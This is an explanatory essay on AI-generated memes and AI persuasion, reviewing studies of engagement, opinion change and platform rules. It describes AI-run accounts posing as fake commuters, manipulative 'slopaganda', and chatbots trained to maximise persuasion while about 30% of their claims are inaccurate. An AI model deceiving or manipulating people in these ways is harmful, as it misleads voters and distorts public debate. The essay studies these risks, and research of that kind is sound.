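# AI-made memes and public opinion, and whether restricting AI can limit their influence

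## What is memetic content, and how can AI influence opinion with it?

Memetic content is content whose form invites people to share, imitate or adapt it. A familiar example is the internet meme, which may be a photograph with a joke across it, a short clip, or a phrase that people rework for their own purposes. Politicians use memes too. Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign used them in its marketing while her supporters shared "coconut tree" and "brat summer" jokes, according to *The Meme Is the Message*, a study of Instagram images from that election (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). AI systems can now produce such images, clips and captions cheaply, and AI agents, which can take actions in software as well as answer users, can post them. A person may see a meme without sharing it, and may share it without changing any opinion, so evidence of one step is weak evidence of the next.

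### From a theory of culture to a picture with a caption

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for "a unit of cultural transmission, or a unit of imitation". He shortened "mimeme", from a Greek root, to sound like "gene". His examples were tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of building arches. He argued that evolution can work with any replicators, not only genes. Replicators are things that get copied, with occasional errors, and that differ in how often they get copied. Pieces of culture seemed to him to qualify because they pass from brain to brain by imitation, change on the way, and compete, chiefly for people's time and attention but also for airtime, billboards and newspaper columns.

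Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground" about whether memes are copied accurately, since a scientist who passes on an idea usually alters it, and he could not say whether a symphony is one meme or hundreds. In TIME's *The Selfish Meme* (1999), he recalled that he had originally wanted only to show readers of a book about genes that genes were not the only conceivable replicators. As an example of a meme, he described teaching his school friends to fold a paper Chinese junk, a craze that then spread through the school about as fast as a measles outbreak.

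Internet users then gave the word a narrower meaning. Abby Rabinowitz, in Nautilus' *The Meme as Meme* (2013), found an early academic use of "Internet meme" in a 2003 article about Jonah Peretti, who later created BuzzFeed. In 2001 Peretti had tried to order Nike shoes bearing the word "sweatshop". Nike refused, he forwarded the correspondence to friends, and the email chain led to him debating a Nike representative on national television. Dawkins called the new usage a "hijacking", because people alter internet memes deliberately, whereas he had imagined random mutation followed by selection. But Science Friday's *The Origin Of The Word ‘Meme’* quotes him telling Wired in 2013 that the new meaning was not far from the old one and covered a subset of it. Deliberate alteration is relevant to AI because a machine can produce the altered versions of an image.

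The definition that many researchers of online culture now use comes from the communication scholar Limor Shifman. Shifman (2013), in *Memes in a Digital World*, treats an internet meme as a family of items, whose makers know of one another's versions and which users circulate, imitate and transform. She separates three things that an imitator can copy or drop:

- *Content* is the ideas and ideology that an item conveys.
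- *Form* is its physical make-up, what the viewer sees and hears.
- *Stance* is the position its maker takes towards the message and the audience, including the tone: earnest, mocking, ironic.

Shifman's main example shows why the separation is useful. In September 2007 Chris Crocker, a young blogger and actor, posted a video in which he wept and shouted at critics of the singer Britney Spears to leave her alone. It drew over two million views in a day. Shifman examined 20 imitations, each with more than 100,000 views. Almost all of them copied the form, with one person shouting in close-up before a white cloth, but only two repeated Crocker's words. The others used irony, which he had not, to ridicule him, Spears or another celebrity, and so mostly reversed his message.

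### Does the theory predict anything?

Memetics, the attempt to build a science on Dawkins's idea, has fared badly. In his introduction to the essay collection *Darwinizing Culture*, Aunger quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who complains that memes "make no predictions and cannot be falsified", and the sceptic Martin Gardner, who calls the vocabulary a cumbersome way to state what everybody knows. Memetics may also be circular, because if the fittest memes are simply the ones that spread, calling a meme fit doesn't explain why it spread.

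Other objections concern the comparison with genes. One is that ideas can recur without being copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives the example of a guest who enjoys a sponge cake and later bakes a similar one, probably using a recipe she already knew. People also tend to pick up an idea from several others at once, which leaves no clear line of descent, and a belief about God is connected to so many other beliefs that it is hard to count as one unit.

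Chvaja (2020) argues in *Why Did Memetics Fail?* that the field failed because its members debated what memes are and whether they reside in brains or behaviour, while a rival school studying the joint evolution of genes and culture built models and tested hypotheses. The *Journal of Memetics* closed in 2005 after publishing 41 original studies in eight years. Even Susan Blackmore, the most ambitious defender of memetics, told Rabinowitz that no scientific discovery had required the theory.

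Shifman concedes much of this in her defence. She proposes to stop looking for biological equivalents and to treat people as agents who decide what to pass on and what to change, whereas Blackmore had described them as machines run by their memes. She argues that once researchers separate content, form and stance, they can trace each one through a set of real videos, and the old ambiguity about the unit does less harm. That seems right, and the Crocker case supports it. But the result is a vocabulary for describing what people copied after they copied it. It can't be used to predict which picture will catch on or whether the picture will persuade anybody. Researchers need engagement data and experiments to settle those questions.

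### From production to opinion, and where AI comes in

Chang and colleagues describe social media as a funnel. Producers supply content, and some of it gains exposure through the producer's network and the algorithm that ranks each user's feed. Part of the audience then engages with it (likes, comments and shares), and each share exposes more people to the content. Any change of opinion would come after these stages, and the platform does not measure it.

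Suppose a city is about to vote on a toll for its main bridge. An opponent of the toll thinks of a meme in which a goose in a toll collector's cap stands in the middle of the road, with the caption "Exact change only".

AI can enter first in the making. An image generator draws the goose in seconds, and a language model writes forty captions for it. It can then help with choosing: the opponent posts five versions and lets software keep the one that collects the most likes, or asks a model to guess the winner beforehand. Next comes the posting. The goose may appear on AI-run accounts, whose posts an AI system writes and publishes with little or no human review, under the names of commuters who do not exist. (Many such accounts with lasting identities, working towards one goal and adapting to reactions, make up an AI swarm.)

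After that, the platform's ranking system, which is also AI, puts the goose in some residents' feeds and leaves it out of others. The opponent does not control this stage, and it may matter more than how cheap the goose was to draw. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, and call for more research on AI systems that distribute content.

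People then share the meme and change it. One resident shares the goose because she hates the toll, another because he thinks the toll's opponents are idiots, and a third adds a traffic warden's cap to make it about parking. Most people scroll past, but an undecided driver laughs and perhaps leans a little further against the toll.

AI can also influence opinion directly, without a post, an account or a feed. A resident can ask a chatbot whether the toll is fair and get an argument written for her alone. If she then posts that argument herself, the AI's text appears on the platform under a real person's name, which is known as human relay.

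### How researchers measure a change of mind

Finding out whether the goose persuaded anyone requires knowing what the same people would have thought without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers construct a comparison. They recruit, say, 10,000 residents and let chance decide which 5,000 see the anti-toll goose. The other 5,000, the control group, see a picture that has nothing to do with tolls. Because chance made the division, the groups should not differ systematically in age, politics or how often they cross the bridge. Everyone then rates their support for the toll from 0 to 100, and the persuasion effect is a subtraction:

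*effect = average opinion of those who saw the message − average opinion of the control group*

If the averages are 48 and 50, the goose meme's estimated effect is 2 percentage points against the toll, though some of that could be luck. If individual answers typically lie about 30 points from the average and each group has 5,000 people, the standard error of the difference is √(30²/5,000 + 30²/5,000) = 0.6 points, and the plausible range for the true effect is roughly 0.8 to 3.2. With only 500 people in each group, the range would be about −1.7 to 5.7, which includes zero, so we couldn't tell whether the meme had any effect. Detecting small effects takes very large samples, or measuring each person's opinion beforehand, which removes some of the noise.

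An average shift in opinion of 2 percentage points can mean that everybody moved slightly, or that one person in 25 moved by 50 points and the rest did not move. Figures from different studies are not always interchangeable, because some measure a shift along a scale of agreement and others measure a change in the share of people who agree.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after chatting with a language model instructed to persuade them of a set position. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. In one of the studies, they followed up with participants a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the goose picture's 2-point effect faded at the same rate, about 0.8 points would remain after a month, but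 the effect of glancing at a picture may not last as long as that of an argument lasting several minutes.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control group also talked with an AI system, but about a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics, so simply chatting with an AI could not explain the difference between the groups. The outcomes included signing petitions and donating money, which require more of a person than moving a slider on a survey.

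Such experiments don't capture how hard it is to get a message seen, because everyone in the treatment group sees it. Suppose one in five adults in the city sees the goose. If it affects them as much as it did participants in the study, the average effect across all adults is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. The effect may well be smaller, because residents also hear from the toll's supporters. Bengio and colleagues name competing viewpoints as one reason laboratory results may overstate real influence.

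View counts have the opposite defect, because they record exposure but provide no comparison. Suppose the goose gets 40,000 views and a survey finds that 80% of its viewers oppose the toll. The ranking system may have shown it mainly to people who had already liked complaints about the toll, in which case the 80% opposed the toll before they saw the goose. View counts can also include bots and repeat views by the same person. Shares are no better as a sign of agreement, as Crocker's video shows. These counts can also understate influence, since a resident may change her mind without liking or sharing anything.

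### Two meanings of keeping AI off platforms

A proposal to limit AI's influence by keeping it off online platforms can mean either of two rules, which overlap less than one might expect. An *account rule* excludes AI-run accounts, whatever they post, while a *content rule* excludes AI-made text, images, audio and video, whoever posts them.

| What happens | Account rule | Content rule |
|---|---|---|
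| An AI-run account posts an AI-made goose | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| An AI-run account posts a goose that a person drew | Blocks it | Allows it |
| A person posts an AI-made goose | Allows it | Blocks it |
| A ranking system promotes a person's hand-drawn goose | Allows it | Allows it |
| A resident discusses the toll with a chatbot in private | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Neither rule applies specifically to memes. Chang and colleagues observe that "meme" refers to a format, while generative AI is a means of production. A content rule would therefore remove an AI-made holiday picture along with the goose meme, but leave every hand-made propaganda meme in place. Both rules also need a cutoff, because AI involvement is a matter of degree. A person might draw the goose and take only the caption from a chatbot, or write the caption and have software translate it. A campaign volunteer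 might glance at two hundred AI-written posts and approve them all, and an account rule has to specify whether that counts as human review.

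## What makes an AI-made meme spread?

The meme format seems to matter more than whether AI made the picture. The most direct evidence is Chang and colleagues' study of 239,526 Instagram images about the 2024 US presidential election. Memes drew more likes and comments than other images, after adjusting for accounts' follower counts, while AI images in general drew fewer. But researchers found that AI-made misleading posts on X did better than other misleading posts, so whether AI-made content does better also depends on what it is compared with.

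### Memes and AI images on Instagram

Chang and colleagues searched posts from 5 April to 9 August 2024 for election keywords and hashtags. Their data exclude the last three months of the campaign because Meta closed CrowdTangle, their search tool, on 14 August.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, used a definition of a meme to estimate the probability that each image was one. Provenance, OpenAI's detector for AI-generated images, flagged those made by AI. An image identified as both a meme and AI-generated counted as an AI meme. One AI meme showed Joe Biden's head on a cyborg, with a caption about preparing him for the debate. A non-AI meme put the words "Kamala Harris has never given birth?" over a portrait of Elizabeth I. Memes made up about 10% of posts, and about 15% of the memes were AI-made.

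The researchers then ran regressions, which estimate how engagement varies with one feature of a post while the others stay fixed. In simplified form, the one that matters most here is:

*engagement = a + b₁ × followers + b₂ × meme + b₃ × AI + b₄ × (meme and AI)*

Follower count was the best predictor of engagement. Meme format (b₂) was associated with 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more engagement, which would move a median post to about the 60th to 64th percentile. AI generation alone (b₃) was associated with less engagement. The last term (b₄) was positive, so AI memes did a little better than the separate figures for meme format and AI generation would predict.

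Even with this "boost", AI memes would beat hand-made ones only if b₄ were large enough to outweigh b₃. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₂ is 0.30, b₃ is −0.10 and b₄ is 0.06. An AI meme would then score 0.26 and a hand-made one 0.30. Chang and colleagues are also inconsistent about where the extra gain was larger, naming likes in their results section and comments in their discussion.

None of this shows that the format caused the engagement. The 139 most prominent accounts used memes in 27.6% of their posts, far more than ordinary accounts did, and an entertainment account with an active audience may get likes whatever it posts. The automatic labels are another weakness. They were right about 85–92% of the time when two research assistants checked 500 images by hand, but only 5.2% of all images were labeled as AI, so the errors could outnumber the AI images. The regressions cover likes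 and comments but not shares, so they measure spread only indirectly. The images also came from the generators of early 2024, which made visible mistakes, such as a soldier with an arm growing out of his head in a picture of Harris as Captain America.

Advertising experiments offer some evidence that the meme format helps posts spread. *Meme advertising for luxury brands* (2026) reports a Facebook test in which a luxury brand's post drew more clicks and engagement with a meme than without one. Survey experiments in the same project suggested that people found the meme funnier because they did not expect it. A meme made people more willing to share a luxury brand's post but not an ordinary brand's, which fits the idea that much of the effect comes from surprise. A politician who posts memes every day may benefit less from them because people come to expect them.

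One possible reason AI images do worse without a joke is that people mark them down once they recognise them as AI-made. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which identical posts drew less engagement when they carried an AI label, especially posts meant to create an emotional connection. But Lai and Yao's *Differences in Perception of Memes Based on Source* found no overall difference in humour ratings or willingness to share between participants told that the memes they were about to see came from AI and those told that people had made them. With only a little over 100 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty. Still, the two results together match the Instagram pattern. Viewers may want a heartfelt picture to come from a person but not care who made a funny one.

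### Why AI images do better on X

X users can propose corrections to misleading posts. These corrections, called Community Notes, become visible if raters with differing views find them helpful. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that had received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. About 7% contained AI-made material. Those posts got roughly 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than other misleading posts, after adjusting for topic, tone, type of media and the author's following.

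*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) extended the period to January 2026 and included notes that never became visible. It counted a post as viral if its combined likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. AI images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among image posts generally, and AI videos were 1.25 times as common among viral videos as among videos generally. Most of this engagement was likes, while genuine pictures with false captions drew relatively more reposts and replies.

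These findings don't contradict those from Instagram, because the studies made different comparisons. Chang and colleagues compared AI images with everything else people posted about the election, including press photographs, whereas the X researchers compared misleading AI posts with other misleading posts. The X researchers also didn't separate memes from other pictures. Many of the AI posts were probably jokes, since Drolsbach and colleagues classed 19% of them as entertainment, compared with 10% of the other misleading posts, and found the AI posts less believable on the whole.

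The X data may also make AI pictures look more viral than they are, because posts enter it when someone writes a note correcting them. Few people bother to correct an obviously fake picture with ten likes, but somebody will probably write a note once it has ten thousand. If so, unpopular AI pictures are missing from the data more often than unpopular posts of other kinds.

### Can AI write a meme that people want to share?

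Engagement data reflect both a meme's quality and the size of the account that posted it. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) compared memes with no account attached. They gave people well-known meme pictures and up to five minutes each to think of captions about work, food or sport, and afterwards asked them to pick their three favourites. One group worked alone and another could consult GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. GPT-4o also captioned the same pictures with no human input. The researchers took 150 memes from each source, and 98 new participants rated random selections for humour, creativity and how likely they would be to share them.

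The AI-only memes had the highest average on all three scales, although their small lead in shareability over the jointly made memes could be due to chance. Almost all of the advantage came from jokes about work. People who consulted GPT-4o produced more captions with less effort, but raters liked their memes no better than those of people working alone.

People working alone made most of the four funniest memes, and people with AI help made half of the four most shareable. Four memes out of 450 is thin evidence, but the top memes matter because engagement is so unequal. Among the prominent Instagram accounts that Chang and colleagues examined, meme images averaged 11,653 likes, while the median was 426. A source whose memes are usually worse but occasionally brilliant could therefore get more engagement than one whose memes are reliably decent.

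No published experiment from 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models. The closest study, *From Perception to Punchline* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025), trained a model specifically to write meme captions. Human raters scored the model's humour at 2.39 out of 5 before the training and 2.83 after it, about level with two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.81) and GPT-4o (2.70). In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked memes made by people first, but its rankings agreed only partly with those of human judges.

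Newer models do have trouble with insiders' jokes. In *MemeBench*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to explain 1,253 Chinese and English memes, about half of them from fans of anime, comics and games. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully explained 60.3% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 40.9%. The models usually described the picture correctly but missed the background knowledge that made it funny. Explaining a joke is a different task from making one, and plenty of successful memes need no background knowledge. But the results suggest that AI will more easily write memes for a broad public than for a close-knit community.

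### What choosing the best version is worth

Chang and colleagues use the term "generative memesis" for making spreadable content with generative AI instead of editing an existing picture. They argue that AI has split meme-making between software, which produces the images, and people, who decide which ones to post and how to frame them so that an audience gets the joke. On this view, memes do well because they involve more human choice than a bare AI picture does.

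This account is plausible, but their data contain only the images that people posted, not those they discarded. Their evidence is that AI-made faces looked happier than photographed ones, which, as they acknowledge, could reflect either users' choices or what image generators tend to draw. The caption experiment suggests otherwise, since participants chose their own favourites, and these still did worse on average than captions that nobody had chosen. Perhaps the audience's reaction matters much more than the maker's taste.

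Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much an audience's choice could add. Return to the goose that opposes the bridge toll, and suppose that each post of it brings 50 views and that 1.2% of viewers share it. Each post then leads to 50 × 0.012 = 0.6 new posts, those lead to 0.36 more, and so on:

*total posts = 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5*

The goose meme stops spreading. Now suppose AI makes 100 versions of it, with share rates that follow a bell curve with an average of 1.2% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best version has a share rate of about 1.2 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 1.95%. Each post of that version leads to 0.975 new ones, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.975) = 40 posts.

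So a share rate about 60% higher produces 16 times as many posts. Near this point, a small change in the share rate changes the total greatly. At 1.9% the total would be 20 posts, and at 2% the formula gives no limit, though in reality the spread would stop as fewer people were left who had not seen the goose.

But nobody knows which version is best until real people have seen them. At a share rate of 1.2%, 100 views produce about one share, and roughly 30% of average versions would get none, so the version that scores highest in such a test is mostly lucky. The table shows approximately what the opponent of the toll could expect from testing all 100 versions and posting the one with the highest measured share rate.

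| Test views per version | Test views in total | Winner's true share rate | Total posts per first post |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 0 | 1.20% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.40% | 3.3 |
| 1,300 | 130,000 | 1.73% | 7.4 |
| 12,000 | 1.2 million | 1.91% | 22 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.95% | 40 |

Raising the number of posts from 2.5 to 22 takes 1.2 million test views. Each time the winning meme starts from a new account, it gains about 20 extra posts, or 1,000 views, so the opponent would have to launch it more than a thousand times before the extra views matched those used in testing. Easy generation therefore helps most those who already have a large audience to test on. Someone with 300 followers can make the 100 geese just as easily but can't find out which one spreads best.

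An AI judge could reduce the amount of testing by discarding weak versions first. Li and colleagues trained models on human rankings of memes, and the best one ordered about 89% of pairs the same way people did across five meme templates. Two others did much worse. In *HumorGen* (2026), a study of jokes about news headlines, an AI judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs, and the three human evaluators agreed among themselves on only about a third. These judges predict what people find funny, which may differ from what they share. They may save the opponent from testing the worst 50 goose memes, but she would still need an audience to choose among the rest.

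### Does sheer volume help?

Someone could also skip testing, post all 100 versions and keep posting more. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) worry about this strategy in *Slopaganda*. They define slopaganda as unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argue that it exceeds older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale (how much can be produced), scope (how many audiences it can be tailored to) and speed. Its volume, they add, may also make it more believable through repetition. They don't count a single fake picture posted by a famous politician, because it relies on the politician's following rather than on quantity. Most of the viral AI images in the news are therefore poor evidence for their argument.

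Researchers have documented more AI-made political content, but not orders of magnitude more. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined websites, X posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for US office and found that detectable AI content rose significantly from 2023 to 2025. It also cites an estimate that AI made about 12% of the images in X posts about the 2024 presidential election. Yet 60% of the misleading image posts that Chrysidis and colleagues collected used real pictures with false captions, and only 16% used AI images. It was already easy to attach a lie to an old photograph. People also don't have more time to look at posts when there are more of them. In the toll example, a thousand goose memes would start a thousand small cascades only if the platform showed each one to its first 50 people.

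AI can produce a version of a meme for every audience, but the versions may not be funny. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) found that when AI translated film memes without human help, its translations were among the worst for most of the films tested. Some of the jokes depended on deliberately odd grammar, which was lost when the AI translated them into correct English. Giving the AI a human analysis of the joke beforehand fixed errors of this kind. Whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive is a separate question that requires experiments on opinion.

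The evidence on speed is about how quickly posts are corrected. In data from Chrysidis and colleagues, the median time before somebody proposed a first note was 11.7 hours for AI images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones. For videos, the figures were 11.3 and 9.1 hours. Once a note had been proposed, raters were at least as likely to agree on it as on notes for other misleading posts. A two-hour delay could matter on the morning of a vote, but it doesn't show that AI content spreads faster.

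Repetition is the factor with the strongest scientific support. Psychologists have known since the 1970s about the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to judge a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, whether or not it is true. Klincewicz and colleagues cite a later review in which the effect held up across different kinds of statement, ways of presenting them and intervals between repetitions. Nobody has established how much large numbers of AI posts add to the effect outside the laboratory, and Klincewicz and colleagues call for more research on how such repetition interacts with other influences on belief.

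The effect applies to claims, and many memes don't make one. Seeing "The toll will double next year" five times may make it feel true, but it is unclear what a resident would come to believe after seeing five memes of a goose saying "Exact change only". In the arithmetic above, a meme spreads by reaching 50 new people with every post, but familiarity grows only when the same people see the message again. To achieve both, a campaign would need many posts that reach the same residents, and varying the goose slightly might keep them from getting bored.

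## Do AI memes and AI arguments change people's minds?

AI-written arguments change minds in experiments. A single message typically moves average opinion by 3 to 9 percentage points, and a conversation of several minutes can move it by 10 or more. The evidence that memes persuade people is weaker. They can sway people's judgement on a specific question, but a field experiment found no average effect on people's politics, and no published experiment appears to have measured how persuasive AI-made memes are. Nearly all the figures come from paid participants who had little choice but to look at the message, whereas people scrolling through a feed can ignore it.

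### Memes

For *The impact of political memes*, Galipeau ran a field experiment that followed the same people over time, randomly assigning them to left-wing memes, right-wing memes or a control group. Answering questions on Reddit as crazytoms2000, Galipeau said that neither set of memes had moved people towards its side compared with the control group, and that the memes had not polarised participants in general. But people who felt close or fairly close to a party moved further towards the views they already held when they got memes from the other side. Galipeau suspects motivated reasoning, in which people defend beliefs that matter to them when something challenges them.

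The backlash needs confirming, because it appeared only in a subgroup, and researchers who divide a sample in several ways will sometimes find an effect by chance. The study also tested whether memes shift people's position between left and right, which they are unlikely to do because that position reflects years of experience. Memes might still shift people's views on an issue they have barely thought about, such as a bridge toll.

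Brace and Wolfe (2025), in *The Effects of Memes on Perceptions and Decision Making*, tested narrower judgements of this kind and found effects. Participants read articles laid out like posts in a Facebook feed. Some then saw memes that supported the article, some saw memes that contradicted it, and others saw memes broken into parts or no memes. Afterwards they answered questions such as whether pit bulls are dangerous and whether they would let their dog play with one off its leash. Memes that contradicted the article had the most influence. A second experiment used short texts explaining what the same memes meant and found similar results. Brace and Wolfe conclude that viewers combine the picture and the words into a "gist", or bottom-line meaning, and use it to make decisions.

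This suggests that a resident who sees the goose meme might come to believe that the toll is a petty nuisance, and she may remember that when she votes. The picture of a goose and the words "Exact change only" imply this together, though neither is a claim about the toll by itself. It is less clear that mockery has any special power, because participants had just read an article making one case, so a supporting meme added little while a contradicting meme gave them something new.

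Lyons (2022), in *Insidiously Trivial*, studied how much people think memes influence them and others. In March 2016, 598 Americans saw either a meme or a partisan news article that made much the same accusation about biofuel funding and used the same photograph. They rated the meme as less likely than the article to influence other people, and much less likely to influence themselves. They were also slightly less willing to post their disagreement with the meme, though willingness was low anyway, averaging 3.1 on a seven-point scale. People were more willing to disagree when the accusation targeted their own party, but the difference between meme and article did not detectably depend on which party was targeted.

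Lyons did not measure opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that memes persuade people. It does show how a misleading meme might go uncorrected, since people ignore memes they think are too silly to matter. Lyons doubts that memes make people switch votes in presidential elections, but thinks they may shape views on issues people know little about.

The meme format can also weaken a true message. *From ‘just jokes’ to ‘biased truth’* (Yeon, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 900 people in which memes featuring politicians amused and engaged participants but made true information less credible. Siding with ordinary people against elites raised both credibility and engagement, even though participants noticed the bias. A campaign that prints the toll's actual revenue on a goose meme may therefore get more likes but convince fewer people.

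None of these four experiments was designed to test AI-made memes. Lyons's memes predate AI image generators, and Brace and Wolfe collected theirs online. The results probably apply to AI-made memes too, but this assumes that a picture made by AI affects viewers as much as the same picture made by a person when they can't tell that AI made it.

### Single messages

Bengio and colleagues list several experiments that directly tested AI-written arguments. In two of them, AI text persuaded people about as well as human text did. In one, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 points and real covert propaganda raised it by 23. In the other, with 25,982 participants, AI messages about policy issues had an effect of 9 points and human messages had an effect of 8. The two experiments covered different subjects, so the gap between 21 and 9 means little.

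Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, examined whether AI could do better by adapting to its audience. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one about immigration with 1,862 Americans and one about schools with 1,819. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
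- a single message tailored to the participant, using answers from the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out the participant's own reasons for changing position.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the effects did not grow in that order. Opinion moved about 2.5 to 4 points toward the other side's policy, and the generic message did roughly as well as the tailored one and the argued conversation. The motivational interview often did worst, and on immigration it had no significant effect. Willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position rose by a similar amount. Participants mostly did not become more willing to see their opponents as reasonable.

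Everyone in these experiments received arguments against their own view, yet average opinion moved towards the message, whereas among Galipeau's party supporters it moved away. One likely reason is that Argyle and colleagues' messages didn't explicitly show which group was speaking, while political memes often make their side obvious. The goose belongs to no party, so it may be less likely to provoke a backlash.

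The failure of tailoring also weakens the argument that AI propaganda will be powerful because it can address every audience separately. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.5 to 2 points, so they might have missed a smaller gain. In the much larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method of tailoring added more than a point. Bengio and colleagues cite other studies that put the benefit at around 3 points, so its size remains uncertain, but even 3 points is less than the effect of a decent generic message.

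### Conversations and facts

In the same British experiments, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, conversations with AI were clearly more persuasive than AI-written messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points and a conversation with it by about 10. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, conversation was 52% more persuasive than a message.

Argyle and colleagues may have found no such advantage because their conversations contained little that their messages lacked. They had checked that GPT-4 made much the same arguments in all four conditions. In the British conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, the models could keep adding evidence. Perhaps conversation persuades mainly because it has room for more argument.

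The effect of different instructions supports this explanation. The researchers gave the models either a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible or a particular strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

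The researchers then counted checkable claims and found that, across strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. If the relationship is causal, 15 extra claims would add about 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points.

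Post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text, also made a difference. The method that worked best had three steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

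This added 2.3 points for open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run or retrain them. The smallest, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no measurable effect. By comparison, the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of OpenAI's own post-training. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the largest model.

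These gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62% when the model was instructed to persuade with information. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would shift average opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

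Being false doesn't seem to make the claims more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it produced more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims, though a listener would still struggle to check 22 of them in nine minutes.

False claims also make it hard to say whether a chatbot's persuasion counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest arguments that lead someone to endorse a new belief. A participant who knows that a chatbot is meant to change her mind, but not that a third of its claims are wrong, falls somewhere between the two. Chatbots' ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, three-turn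 conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points among 2,190 people, and the effect was still there two months later.

### Elections, and a dispute about facts

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested conversations with AI during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The AI argued for one of the top two candidates, chosen at random. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, reports that a six-minute conversation in the United States shifted support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the shift remained when researchers contacted participants again weeks later, a little less than the 36–42% that remained after a month in the British experiments.

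The effects were larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where fewer people had a party line to follow. Support among sceptics rose by almost 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure. Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to change because most voters have already heard a great deal about them, while a local issue such as a bridge toll is more like the ballot measure.

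Lin and colleagues also stopped some of the models from using facts and evidence, and the persuasion effect fell by more than half. That seems to confirm that most of the effect comes from facts, although Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation generally. If it does, the drop is weaker evidence for the importance of facts than it appears.

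In their own experiments, with 19,145 participants, the information instruction from the British study showed no overall benefit. In the second experiment, it raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0 points, and an earlier OpenAI model had also done worse with it in the first experiment. Across 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with opinion change, but urging people to do something, such as call their state representative, was associated with larger shifts.

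Cause and effect could be reversed in that last result, because a chatbot may suggest calling a representative only after the person has started to agree. Still, the OpenAI results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more facts always make a chatbot more persuasive. Facts clearly help some models persuade, but telling other models to use more facts can make them less persuasive.

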